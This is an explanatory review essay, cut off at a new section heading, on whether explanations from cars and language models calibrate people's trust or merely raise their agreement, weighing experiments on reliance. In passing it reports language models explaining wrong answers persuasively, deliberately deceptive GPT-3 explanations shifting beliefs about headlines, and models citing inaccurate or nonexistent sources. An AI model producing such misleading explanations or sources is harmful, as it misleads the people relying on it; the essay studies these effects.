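# Whether explanations from automated systems produce appropriate trust or mere compliance

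## What trust, reliance and compliance mean

Many automated systems now give reasons for what they do. A car can display why it slowed down, and a language model can justify almost any answer at length. Designers add such explanations partly to help people decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. People often do follow a system more once it gives a reason, but it is still disputed whether the explanation lets them judge when the system is right or simply makes them more willing to agree.

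Suppose a car is steering and keeping its distance on a motorway. It brakes, a voice message announces "obstacle ahead", and the driver lets it brake. Her behaviour has at least four possible causes. She may have learned that the car brakes for good reasons in dry weather and bad ones in heavy rain, and today is dry (calibrated trust). She may think the car is always right (blanket trust). She may not have thought about it at all, because she has been through a few hundred earlier brakings (habit). Or she may assume that the engineers know better than she does and that it isn't her place to object when the car gives a reason (deference). A camera in the cabin would show her keeping her foot off the accelerator in all four cases.

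The causes lead to different behaviour only when the car makes a mistake, such as braking for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. The driver who knows the car's weak spots has some chance of catching the mistake, and the others have much less. Written records have the same limit as the camera. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that transcripts show what users write next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions.

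### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A driver has no need to trust her car if the outcome is certain or if nothing bad can happen to her.

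*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers that reported experiments on trust in AI. Only 22 defined trust, and ten of those used Lee and See's definition.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See describe a chain that runs from beliefs about the system to the attitude of trust, then to an intention and finally to behaviour. Other factors can intervene along the way. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also raise or lower reliance even when trust stays the same.

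People can also follow advice they don't trust. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient who follows a doctor's treatment without trusting it, because there is no alternative. A recent interview study, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), found that the same students trusted human experts but seldom went to them, and distrusted AI systems but used them constantly. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but liked being able to ask in private, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." So researchers can't use a trust questionnaire to measure reliance, or infer trust from how often people follow a system.

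### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

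An overall match between trust and performance is a fairly weak standard, and Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine over the long run. A driver who thinks "this car is pretty good" may be correct on average, but she can better decide when to rely on the car if she knows that it is good at following the car in front and bad at handling stationary objects after dark.

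A trusting temperament is different from overtrust. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures in one condition, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

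### Appropriate reliance

Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagreeing when it is incorrect, but cautions that the literature has not settled the term. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) favour a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on that ability. The stricter definition is the relevant one here because a person can accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice without being able to tell them apart.

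To illustrate the difference, suppose a system answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets eight right. Three users see its answers and accept or reject each one.

| User | Accepts | Agreement with the system | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten | 100% | 10 minus the 2 wrong ones = 8 |
| B | The eight right ones | 80% | 10 |
| C | Six right ones and both wrong ones | 80% | 6 |

Only B shows appropriate reliance, although A agrees with the system most often. C agrees with the system exactly as often as B but gets four more answers wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with a system that is right two thirds of the time. People who follow it two thirds of the time may get anywhere from a third to all of their decisions right.

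Luck is an unlikely explanation for B. There are 45 ways to pick two answers out of ten, so someone who rejected two at random would have a 1 in 45 chance of rejecting exactly the two wrong ones.

User A is harder to judge than the table suggests. A may have perfectly calibrated trust, believing that the system is right about 80% of the time, but be unable to tell which answers are wrong. Accepting everything is then sensible. Rejecting two answers at random would lower the expected score from 8 to 6.8, because the rejected answers would usually be right. Raees and Papangelis describe this case too, noting that people who accept everything from an accurate system may do well but are "merely complying". So a user's trust can be calibrated across a set of cases even when the user can't tell whether to rely on the system in a particular one. To help A rely on the system as B does, an explanation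 has to add information about the individual case.

A person can also agree with a system without relying on it. If the driver had already seen the obstacle and was about to brake, the car's message changed nothing. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts only cases where the human's recommendation and the AI's differ.

This distinction matters when interpreting experiments, because a general rise in agreement increases the share of appropriate responses whenever the advice is right more often than not, even if people are no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the explanations' effect on agreement did not detectably differ between right and wrong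 advice.

### Two meanings of compliance

Research on alarms uses "compliance" in a narrow sense, to mean acting when an alarm sounds. Staying passive while the alarm is silent is called "reliance". People comply with a smoke alarm when they get up because it goes off, and rely on it when they sleep through the night because it hasn't. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that these might be two separate dimensions of trust, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, built an analysis of warning systems on the distinction.

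If people responded to each kind of evidence separately, false alarms would weaken only their response to alarms, and misses would weaken only their willingness to stay passive. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the needle left its safe range. One group worked unaided. A second had an aid that gave a spoken alert at every failure and no false alarms. The other two groups had aids that were right on only 48 of 80 trials. One aid gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, and the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms.

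Misses had the effect the theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid followed the target less well because they were watching the gauge, but they answered a genuine alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41). False alarms did more harm. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to answer a genuine alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also followed the target poorly when the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are noticeable and annoying enough to lower a person's opinion of the whole system. Each group had only about eight students, so the lack of any effect of misses on the response to alerts is weaker evidence than the clear effect of false alarms on both behaviours.

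This matters for explanations because they nearly always accompany an alarm or an action. The driver gets an explanation when the car brakes, but not during the thousands of moments when it doesn't, even though the driver depends on it just as much then.

From here on, "compliance" has the wider meaning of following a system without regard to whether it is right in the case at hand. Blanket trust, habit and deference all lead to it. "Signal compliance" means acting on an alarm, and "reliance" keeps its general meaning of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. A pilot who acts on a warning because she knows it is accurate shows signal compliance but not compliance in the wider sense. The two can also occur together. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students kept responding to a warning light to the end, even in conditions where it carried no valid information.

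The original papers use these terms loosely. Vereschak and colleagues warn against confusing them, but they define compliance in one passage as deciding to ask for a recommendation and in another use it to mean changing one's answer after receiving one.

### What the driver is supposed to be doing

Whether reliance on a car is appropriate depends on what the car leaves the driver to do. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). Most of the research on explanations to drivers concerns the middle levels.

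In Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver "must constantly supervise", according to a chart by SAE International (2021). An example is a traffic-jam assistant that keeps the lane and follows the vehicle ahead. In Level 3, or conditional automation, the car does all the driving within certain limits, such as particular roads, speeds or weather. The driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control. An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request.

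Reading a message on a phone while the car is silent is therefore overreliance at Level 2, but at Level 3 the system is designed to allow it. A supervising driver at Level 2 who hears the explanation "obstacle ahead" can look through the windscreen and check. A Level 3 driver who was reading has a few seconds to find out what is going on, and may do best to take the wheel first and work out the reason afterwards. Obeying a takeover request promptly is then no sign of poor judgement, so it is hard to use such requests to test whether drivers are merely complying.

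### Kinds of explanation

The message in the car could have taken several forms. "The car is braking" describes what the system is doing, while "Obstacle ahead" gives the reason. Koo and colleagues compared these two kinds of message in a driving experiment. A third form gives the system's confidence, for instance "possible obstacle, 60% confidence". Any of them can come before or after the act. A message before the braking gives the driver a chance to look and overrule the system, while one afterwards can only affect how much she trusts it next time.

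Lee and See divide the information behind trust slightly differently, into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Their "why" is the designers' intention, whereas "obstacle ahead" is the reason for a single action. A driver who knows that the braking system was built for city traffic has reason to doubt it on a motorway, even if every message sounds plausible.

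Jakubik and colleagues had people decide on loan applications with the help of an AI recommendation. Some participants also saw how much weight the model gave to each input, such as income or credit score. Others saw the predicted financial return of lending and of refusing. The weights described the model as a whole and were the same for every applicant, so participants could learn something from them about how the model worked but could not use them alone to identify the applications it got wrong. The predicted returns did change with each applicant, but they came from the same model as the recommendation, and a model that is wrong about a loan will usually be wrong about its return as well.

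## The case that explanations bring trust into line with performance

A driver can match her trust to her car's abilities only if she can find out what they are. Watching it drive is slow and leaves gaps. After one summer, she may know how the car handles traffic but not how it handles ice. Supporters of explanations argue that telling people how a system works and where it fails can fill those gaps, so that they rely on it where it does well and take over where it doesn't. Lee and See make this argument in full, advising designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be better because its operators can understand it.

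### From an explanation to a better prediction

Each of Lee and See's three kinds of information helps a person predict failure in a different way. Performance information, such as a track record, lets a driver expect similar results in similar conditions. Process information describes the system's mechanism, so it also helps in conditions she has never met. Purpose information covers the range of conditions the designers had in mind. People also infer one kind from another, for instance by working out from the mechanism how well the system will perform. Lee and See argue that trust based on several kinds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile.

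Suppose a car's manual explains that the car finds its lane with a camera, and that the camera loses the road markings when the sun is low. The driver can infer that the car will steer badly on westbound roads in the evening. While the sun is ahead of her, she trusts the steering less, but she still trusts the car to keep its distance because it uses radar for that. She puts her hands on the wheel and corrects the car if it drifts. How well the car steers then either confirms what she read or gives her reason to revise it.

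This can go wrong at any point. The manual may be mistaken or too vague, and the driver may forget it by the evening or fail to notice the sun. She may also steer worse than the car does, even when the sun partly blinds its camera. In that case she gains nothing by taking over, even though she knows exactly where the car is weak.

Lee and See's review of research on older kinds of automation gives the argument some support. People continued to rely on a faulty machine if they knew about the fault beforehand. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because operators can work around an error they can predict. Pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was only partly reliable divided their attention more sensibly between the display and the raw data.

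Explanations might also help break a cycle in which people who distrust a system stop using it and then have little chance to see it do well. Lee and See point out that this problem is worst for automation that carries out actions, because people can't observe how it performs unless they switch it on.

### Telling people in advance why a system fails

In three experiments reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. So when the aid was reliable, the explanation moved trust in the right direction.

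But it also increased trust and reliance when the trust was unwarranted. A student who learns that shadows can fool the aid, for example, finds its mistakes easier to forgive, but she still doesn't know how common they are. She also can't predict them unless she can spot the slides where shadows are a problem.

Researchers at Ulm University measured trust during a simulated motorway drive. In their first experiment, 31 people played Tetris in a Level 3 car that overtook other vehicles by itself. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each manoeuvre. In the group whose car worked throughout, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. In the other group, the car malfunctioned halfway, gave a warning and stopped at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06 but was back at 5.74 one manoeuvre later. An early takeover request caused a similar dip and recovery. Trust fell again after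 a second request near the end of the drive and had not recovered when the session finished.

The second experiment tested the effect of advance information on 47 people in four groups. Two groups learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. The other two groups heard only that the car had a safe mode. When the malfunction occurred, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 among the uninformed drivers and only from 5.75 to 5.67 among the informed ones.

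The informed drivers may have already allowed for the failure, so it gave them no reason to change their minds. If so, they should have trusted the car less before they set off, but any such difference was too small to detect (5.19 against 5.33 for the other drivers). Perhaps learning about the glare lowered their trust and seeing the car stop safely raised it again. Or the briefing may simply have reassured them. It would be more useful to know whether informed drivers trusted the car less when a white lorry pulled alongside, but the researchers measured trust only by questionnaire and at fixed points in the drive.

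The groups were also small, with 11 uninformed and 12 informed drivers experiencing the malfunction. The dip in trust was statistically significant in one group but not the other, which does not show that the two dips differed. Hearing the reason for the malfunction may have mattered as well as practising it, because everyone in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without being told why it happened, and their trust still dropped when the real one came.

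### Calibrated trust without better decisions

A general warning about glare leaves the driver to recognise the risky moments herself. A confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely a particular output is to be right, removes that step.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early test with a machine-learning model. The researchers asked 72 online workers to guess from eight facts in a census record whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered first, then saw information from the AI, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

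When people couldn't see the AI's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they switched much more often when confidence was above 80%. This held even for participants who couldn't see the AI's answer when deciding whether to hand it the case. The score calibrated trust case by case, as supporters of explanations hope explanations will. But final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it.

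The main objection to this view is that calibration looks like a poor aim if trust can match performance without improving decisions. The two findings are compatible, however, as some arithmetic shows. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. So over any batch of cases, the gain from using the person's answers instead of the AI's is the person's accuracy on that batch minus the AI's.

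Suppose half the cases are easy for the AI, which gets 95% of them right, and half are hard, with 55% right. A person working alone gets 75% of the easy cases right and 50% of the hard ones. If she always follows the AI, she scores 75%. A confidence score shows her which cases are hard for the AI, but if she overrides it on all of those, her total drops to 72.5% because she gets even fewer of them right. If she instead has information the AI lacks and can get 65% of the hard cases right, overriding the AI on them raises her total to 80%. Her trust in the AI may be equally well calibrated whether overriding it lowers her score or raises it.

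The participants were much like the first version of this person. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. They seldom disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so trusting it more changed few of their answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that calibration should help when people have knowledge the system lacks.

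The arithmetic behind that reply is convincing, but their experiment hardly tested it. In half the conditions, they withheld marital status from the model and told participants that they had this fact and the model did not. This reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so participants could add little. Each combination of conditions also had only nine participants.

A person deciding whether to rely on a system also needs to know how well she performs herself, and the system's confidence score doesn't show that. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

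### Accuracy figures for similar cases

Five years later, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) returned to guessing incomes in *Beyond Predictions*, with 272 people. Those who worked alone got 78% right, close to the AI's 80%.

The researchers wanted a system that could identify its own strengths and weaknesses, so they trained a second model, a decision tree, on the first model's right and wrong predictions. The tree sorted people into groups by facts such as age and education, and the researchers calculated how often the first model had been right for each group. Some participants saw the AI's answer, its overall accuracy of 80%, and its accuracy for similar individuals, for example 82.5%. Others saw the answer with a confidence score, the answer after a briefing on overall accuracy, or the answer alone.

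Each participant judged 40 cases, and the AI was wrong on eight. The researchers chose four of these errors to have a low confidence score and a low accuracy figure, which gave a useful warning, and four to have misleadingly high ones. They counted how often people's final answers matched the AI's, separately for right and wrong advice. The table shows how each kind of information multiplied the odds of a match, compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. Doubling the odds would raise an 80% chance of a match to about 89%.

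| Information added to the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong, figures low | AI wrong, figures high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.3 | 1.4 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The briefing on overall accuracy seems to have made people slightly more likely to agree with advice, right or wrong, although the increases for wrong advice could be due to chance. The case-by-case figures were more useful because they led people to follow right advice more often and to reject more of the wrong advice that came with a low figure.

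They also accepted more of the wrong advice that came with a high figure. Over all eight errors, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and neither kind of figure significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice. This was partly because the researchers chose to give half the errors a misleading figure. Participants' ability to tell good advice from bad depended mainly on how well the figures distinguished the two, so they would presumably have caught more errors if the figures had been better, and fewer if they had been worse.

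Final accuracy was 79.0% with the AI's answer alone, 79.6% with the briefing, 82.5% with confidence scores and 81.5% with accuracy for similar people. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. This result is more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues', and it fits their idea that calibration helps when people have something to contribute. But Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence score improves on an AI's help without one, whereas Behzad and colleagues compared each group with people who had no AI. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the confidence group's lead of 3.5 percentage points over people who saw only the AI's answer is on the edge of statistical significance, and the 2.5-point lead of the group shown accuracy for similar people falls short of it.

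There was also no sign that the figures worked by improving anyone's understanding. The groups didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the way the AI made its suggestions, or in how much they said they trusted it. This may be because they saw only the number produced by the decision tree. The tree itself could have supplied reasons for the AI's weak spots, but the researchers thought that showing it would overwhelm people.

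### Reasons for a single output

Most of the favourable evidence is about telling people how reliable the system is, either in general or in cases like the present one. Someone given only a reason for a single action, such as "obstacle ahead", still doesn't know how often the car is right when it gives a reason.

Zhang and colleagues tried explanations of this kind in a second experiment. Participants saw a bar for each fact in the census record, coloured orange if it pushed the model towards a high income and blue if it pushed the other way. People switched to the AI's answer about equally often at every level of the AI's confidence, as they did with no extra information. The researchers had expected people to become wary in uncertain cases, because no bar would stand out.

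Only nine people took part, too few to show that such explanations have no effect on trust. The comparison with confidence scores is more informative. People who saw a score switched significantly more often than those who saw the bars, although the score group also had only nine people. The bars did contain a clue to the model's uncertainty, but people had to compare the orange and blue lengths and notice that they nearly balanced. Some researchers defend explanations of single outputs for a different reason, that they can make an answer easier to check.

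An explanation of a single output can still teach people something general. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations showed that an image classifier was treating snow as a sign of a husky. Anyone who had seen those explanations would know to doubt the classifier the next time a dog appeared in snow. The driver could learn the same way if she heard "obstacle ahead" three times and each time saw a plastic bag.

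## The case that explanations win agreement whether or not the system is right

Many researchers doubt that people usually test the reasons a system gives them, as a driver does when she hears "obstacle ahead" and looks for the obstacle. They think an explanation mostly makes people readier to accept what the system says. Acceptance bias is a person's general readiness to accept a system's outputs, right or wrong, and discrimination is how well she separates the right ones from the wrong ones. If an explanation raises her acceptance bias without improving her discrimination, she will accept more of the right outputs and more of the wrong ones.

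### Why people might accept a reason without testing it

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people decide whether to follow a system based on their overall opinion of its competence, and rarely weigh each explanation on its merits. A car that gives reasons for braking seems to know what it is doing, so the driver trusts it more whenever it brakes, including when it brakes by mistake.

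The quality of a language model's prose may have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) lists fluency and superficial signs of expertise among the shortcuts people may use in place of analysis. Fluent text can feel true, but a language model may write just as fluently about a false claim. Training may make this worse, because people prefer long, detailed answers and developers often tune models on people's preferences. This is probably why the models explain themselves even when nobody asks.

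Checking an explanation also takes effort, while accepting it takes none. To test "obstacle ahead", the driver has to look up, search the road and decide whether what she sees is worth braking for. If the car has nearly always been right, most of her checks will have been unnecessary, and she may understandably stop making them.

The accounts based on competence, fluency and effort all predict that explanations will increase acceptance of right and wrong outputs together, but they differ on what should prevent this. If people treat explanations as a sign of competence, seeing the system make obvious mistakes should weaken that impression. If they respond to fluency, a contradiction in the text should make them less accepting. If they are saving effort, they should catch more errors when something makes them stop and think.

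### When the AI is no better than its users

Several early experiments found that people did better with an AI that explained its answers than alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) questioned what those results show, because the AI in every experiment they reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone got 51.1% right, the AI got 87.0% and the two together got 74.6%. With a gap that large, people will score higher simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

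Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions that the AI answered about as accurately as people did. They recruited 1,626 online workers, and about 100 people completed each version of each task. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 84% of them. Others answered logic questions from a prep book for the US law-school admission test, where the AI was right on 65%. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for an answer.

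People judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence score. The AI scored 84% by itself. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer did not raise people's score, which was 88%. But on both beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw the explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Because each beer review had only two possible answers, the lower score on the AI's mistakes means that people accepted more of them.

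On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only the confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less after spotting a few. That would explain why the explanations stopped persuading people, but not why people did better with them than without. Perhaps some highlighted phrases supported the AI's answer so poorly that people noticed the mistake.

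Some participants also saw highlights for the opposite answer. When the AI's confidence was low, they agreed with it less often than participants who saw only highlights supporting its answer. But their final scores were no better overall, and neither were those of participants shown the AI's confidence scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

### Language models that explain wrong answers

Kim and colleagues tested the kind of explanation that chatbots now give by default. They asked 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the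 model.

| What came with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 8.8 percentage points and with wrong answers by 6.7, averaged over responses with and without sources. Accuracy rose by only about one point because the extra errors nearly cancelled out the extra correct answers. Without sources, the increase for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which by a rough calculation could be due to chance, so the averages are better evidence.

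Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Without sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. An explanation also made people less inclined to ask a follow-up question. When the model was wrong and gave neither an explanation nor sources, 65% wanted to ask one, but with an explanation only 28% did.

Sources had a more useful effect. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, although people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. If the links had served only as a sign of credibility, agreement with wrong answers should have risen too. Forty-five participants wrote that they went against the model when the sources contradicted it. But the links in this experiment were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues note that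 language models sometimes supply sources that are inaccurate or don't exist.

Contradictions also seem to have helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the model answered yes and then gave the population as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. We would expect this if fluent text persuades people until they notice something wrong in it. But the researchers did not control which explanations contained contradictions, and people may have found those three questions easier for other reasons.

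*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured belief instead of agreement. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could revise their ratings. Some saw only the label, and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Labelling a false headline "true" raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. Labelling a true headline "false" lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72.

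A wrong label did more damage when it came with a reason. Danry and colleagues also found that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because people who already lean towards the truth have more room to change their ratings when a misleading explanation contradicts their view than when an honest one confirms it.

Two other results complicate the idea that people merely respond to a sign of competence. Participants who trusted AI more were swayed more by wrong labels, but adding a reason had no detectably greater effect on them than on anyone else. Explanations whose conclusions didn't follow from their premises were also less convincing, so the content made some difference. The researchers had filtered GPT-3's output for relevance and checked the logic of each explanation, so participants read fairly polished material. It is unclear whether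 a shift of a third of a point in belief changes what a person does.

### Explanations by example

A system can also explain an output by showing similar cases. An AI that identifies birds, for instance, might show other pictures that it put in the same species. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) ran an experiment with 274 people to compare explanations that gave examples, explanations that pointed out the important features of a case, and explanations that did both. They found no sign that any of these improved people's reliance compared with advice alone. People relied more on wrong recommendations when the explanations contained examples, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

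Not every study finds that explanations increase errors along with correct answers. Casolin and colleagues describe earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues in which people who saw explanations switched to correct advice more often, with no significant change in how often they kept their own correct answers when the advice was wrong.

Specialists may also respond differently from online workers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on clinicians, reports an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image regions behind it. The last increase was not statistically significant. Surgeons who can already read the scan may gain little from such a map.

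### The 2026 critique of explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* and list the idea that explanations can calibrate trust as one of the field's five false assumptions. They criticize explanations that developers add to complex models afterwards, often by building a simpler model that imitates the original. They argue that such an explanation can be simple enough to follow or faithful to what the model does, but not both. They would rather have experts test AI systems and certify that they perform well. Medicine has a precedent in acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

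Afroogh and colleagues' main evidence on trust is the paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which they quote as having found that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence". But the quotation comes from the paper's introduction, where it describes earlier work, not the experiment's results.

In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them. On the meals the AI got wrong, people who saw everything at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to answer, wait or click first and 49% for those who had no AI.

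Every group that received the AI's advice in Buçinca and colleagues' study also received an explanation, so the results can't show whether people accepted bad advice because of the explanations or would have accepted it without them. The results do support the effort account, since people caught more errors when the design made them slow down, even though the explanations were the same.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI that gave explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't prevent the drop, but finding out whether they made it worse would require a comparison with the same AI without explanations. Afroogh and colleagues also describe a neuroradiology study, *Beyond the Hype* (2023), as evidence that fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. The study's title names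 GPT-3.5, however, so it is unwise to rely on their description.

More awkwardly, some of their evidence counts against their case. They cite findings that detailed explanations reduce people's trust by alerting them to a system's limits, and they concede that this could count as a success. An explanation that lowers trust where the system is weak does what its designers hoped.

Some of the evidence is more solid. Afroogh and colleagues correctly cite Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. They also mention a study in which people trusted placebic explanations, which contain no useful information, about as much as real ones. These findings give good reason to doubt that an explanation alone will calibrate trust. The claim that explanations cannot do so goes much further, and the effects of sources and contradictions in Kim and colleagues'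 experiment count against it.

### When more agreement is worth having

Even if explanations only make people agree more, their defenders can reply that this pays off when the system is usually right.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of a system. Because there are only two options, she gets a question right whenever she rejects a wrong answer. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of the system's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by 10 points, to 80% and 60%, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

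| System's accuracy | Her correct answers without explanations | Her correct answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 + 5 = 68 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| 50% | 35 + 25 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

In each sum, the first number counts the right answers she accepts and the second counts the wrong answers she rejects. Explanations gain her nine correct decisions and lose her one with the better system, but gain five and lose five with the worse one. If the system were right less than half the time, the same explanations would lower her score.

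The change in users' accuracy is the system's accuracy times the rise in acceptance of right answers, minus its error rate times the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. At 90% system accuracy, explanations reduce users' accuracy only if acceptance of wrong answers rises more than nine times as much as acceptance of right ones. The increases that Kim and colleagues measured (8.8 and 6.7 points) added only about one point to accuracy because their model was wrong half the time. If explanations had the same effect with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would add about seven points.

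The meal experiment had a similar result. People who were immediately shown the AI's suggestions and explanations found the right ingredient 56% of the time overall, compared with 42% for people without AI, even though they did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong. The AI helped on average, but this comparison can't separate the effect of its explanations from the effect of its suggestions.

The reply is limited because it treats all errors as equally harmful. In the 90% example, the person accepts nine more right answers for each extra wrong one, so explanations do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is easy to imagine when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind.

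She would also have scored 90 by accepting everything. If explanations only increase agreement, telling people to follow the system would work at least as well, without giving them the impression that they had checked anything.

Finally, a system that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse in particular conditions. Suppose a car's warnings are right 95% of the time in ordinary light but only 40% when the sun is low. A driver who has become more willing to believe "obstacle ahead" will make better decisions on most journeys but worse ones when the sun is low.

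## The case that explanations help only when they make checking easier

Other researchers believe explanations improve decisions only by making a particular output easier to check. They think people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain, and accept the output unchecked when the effort is too great.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

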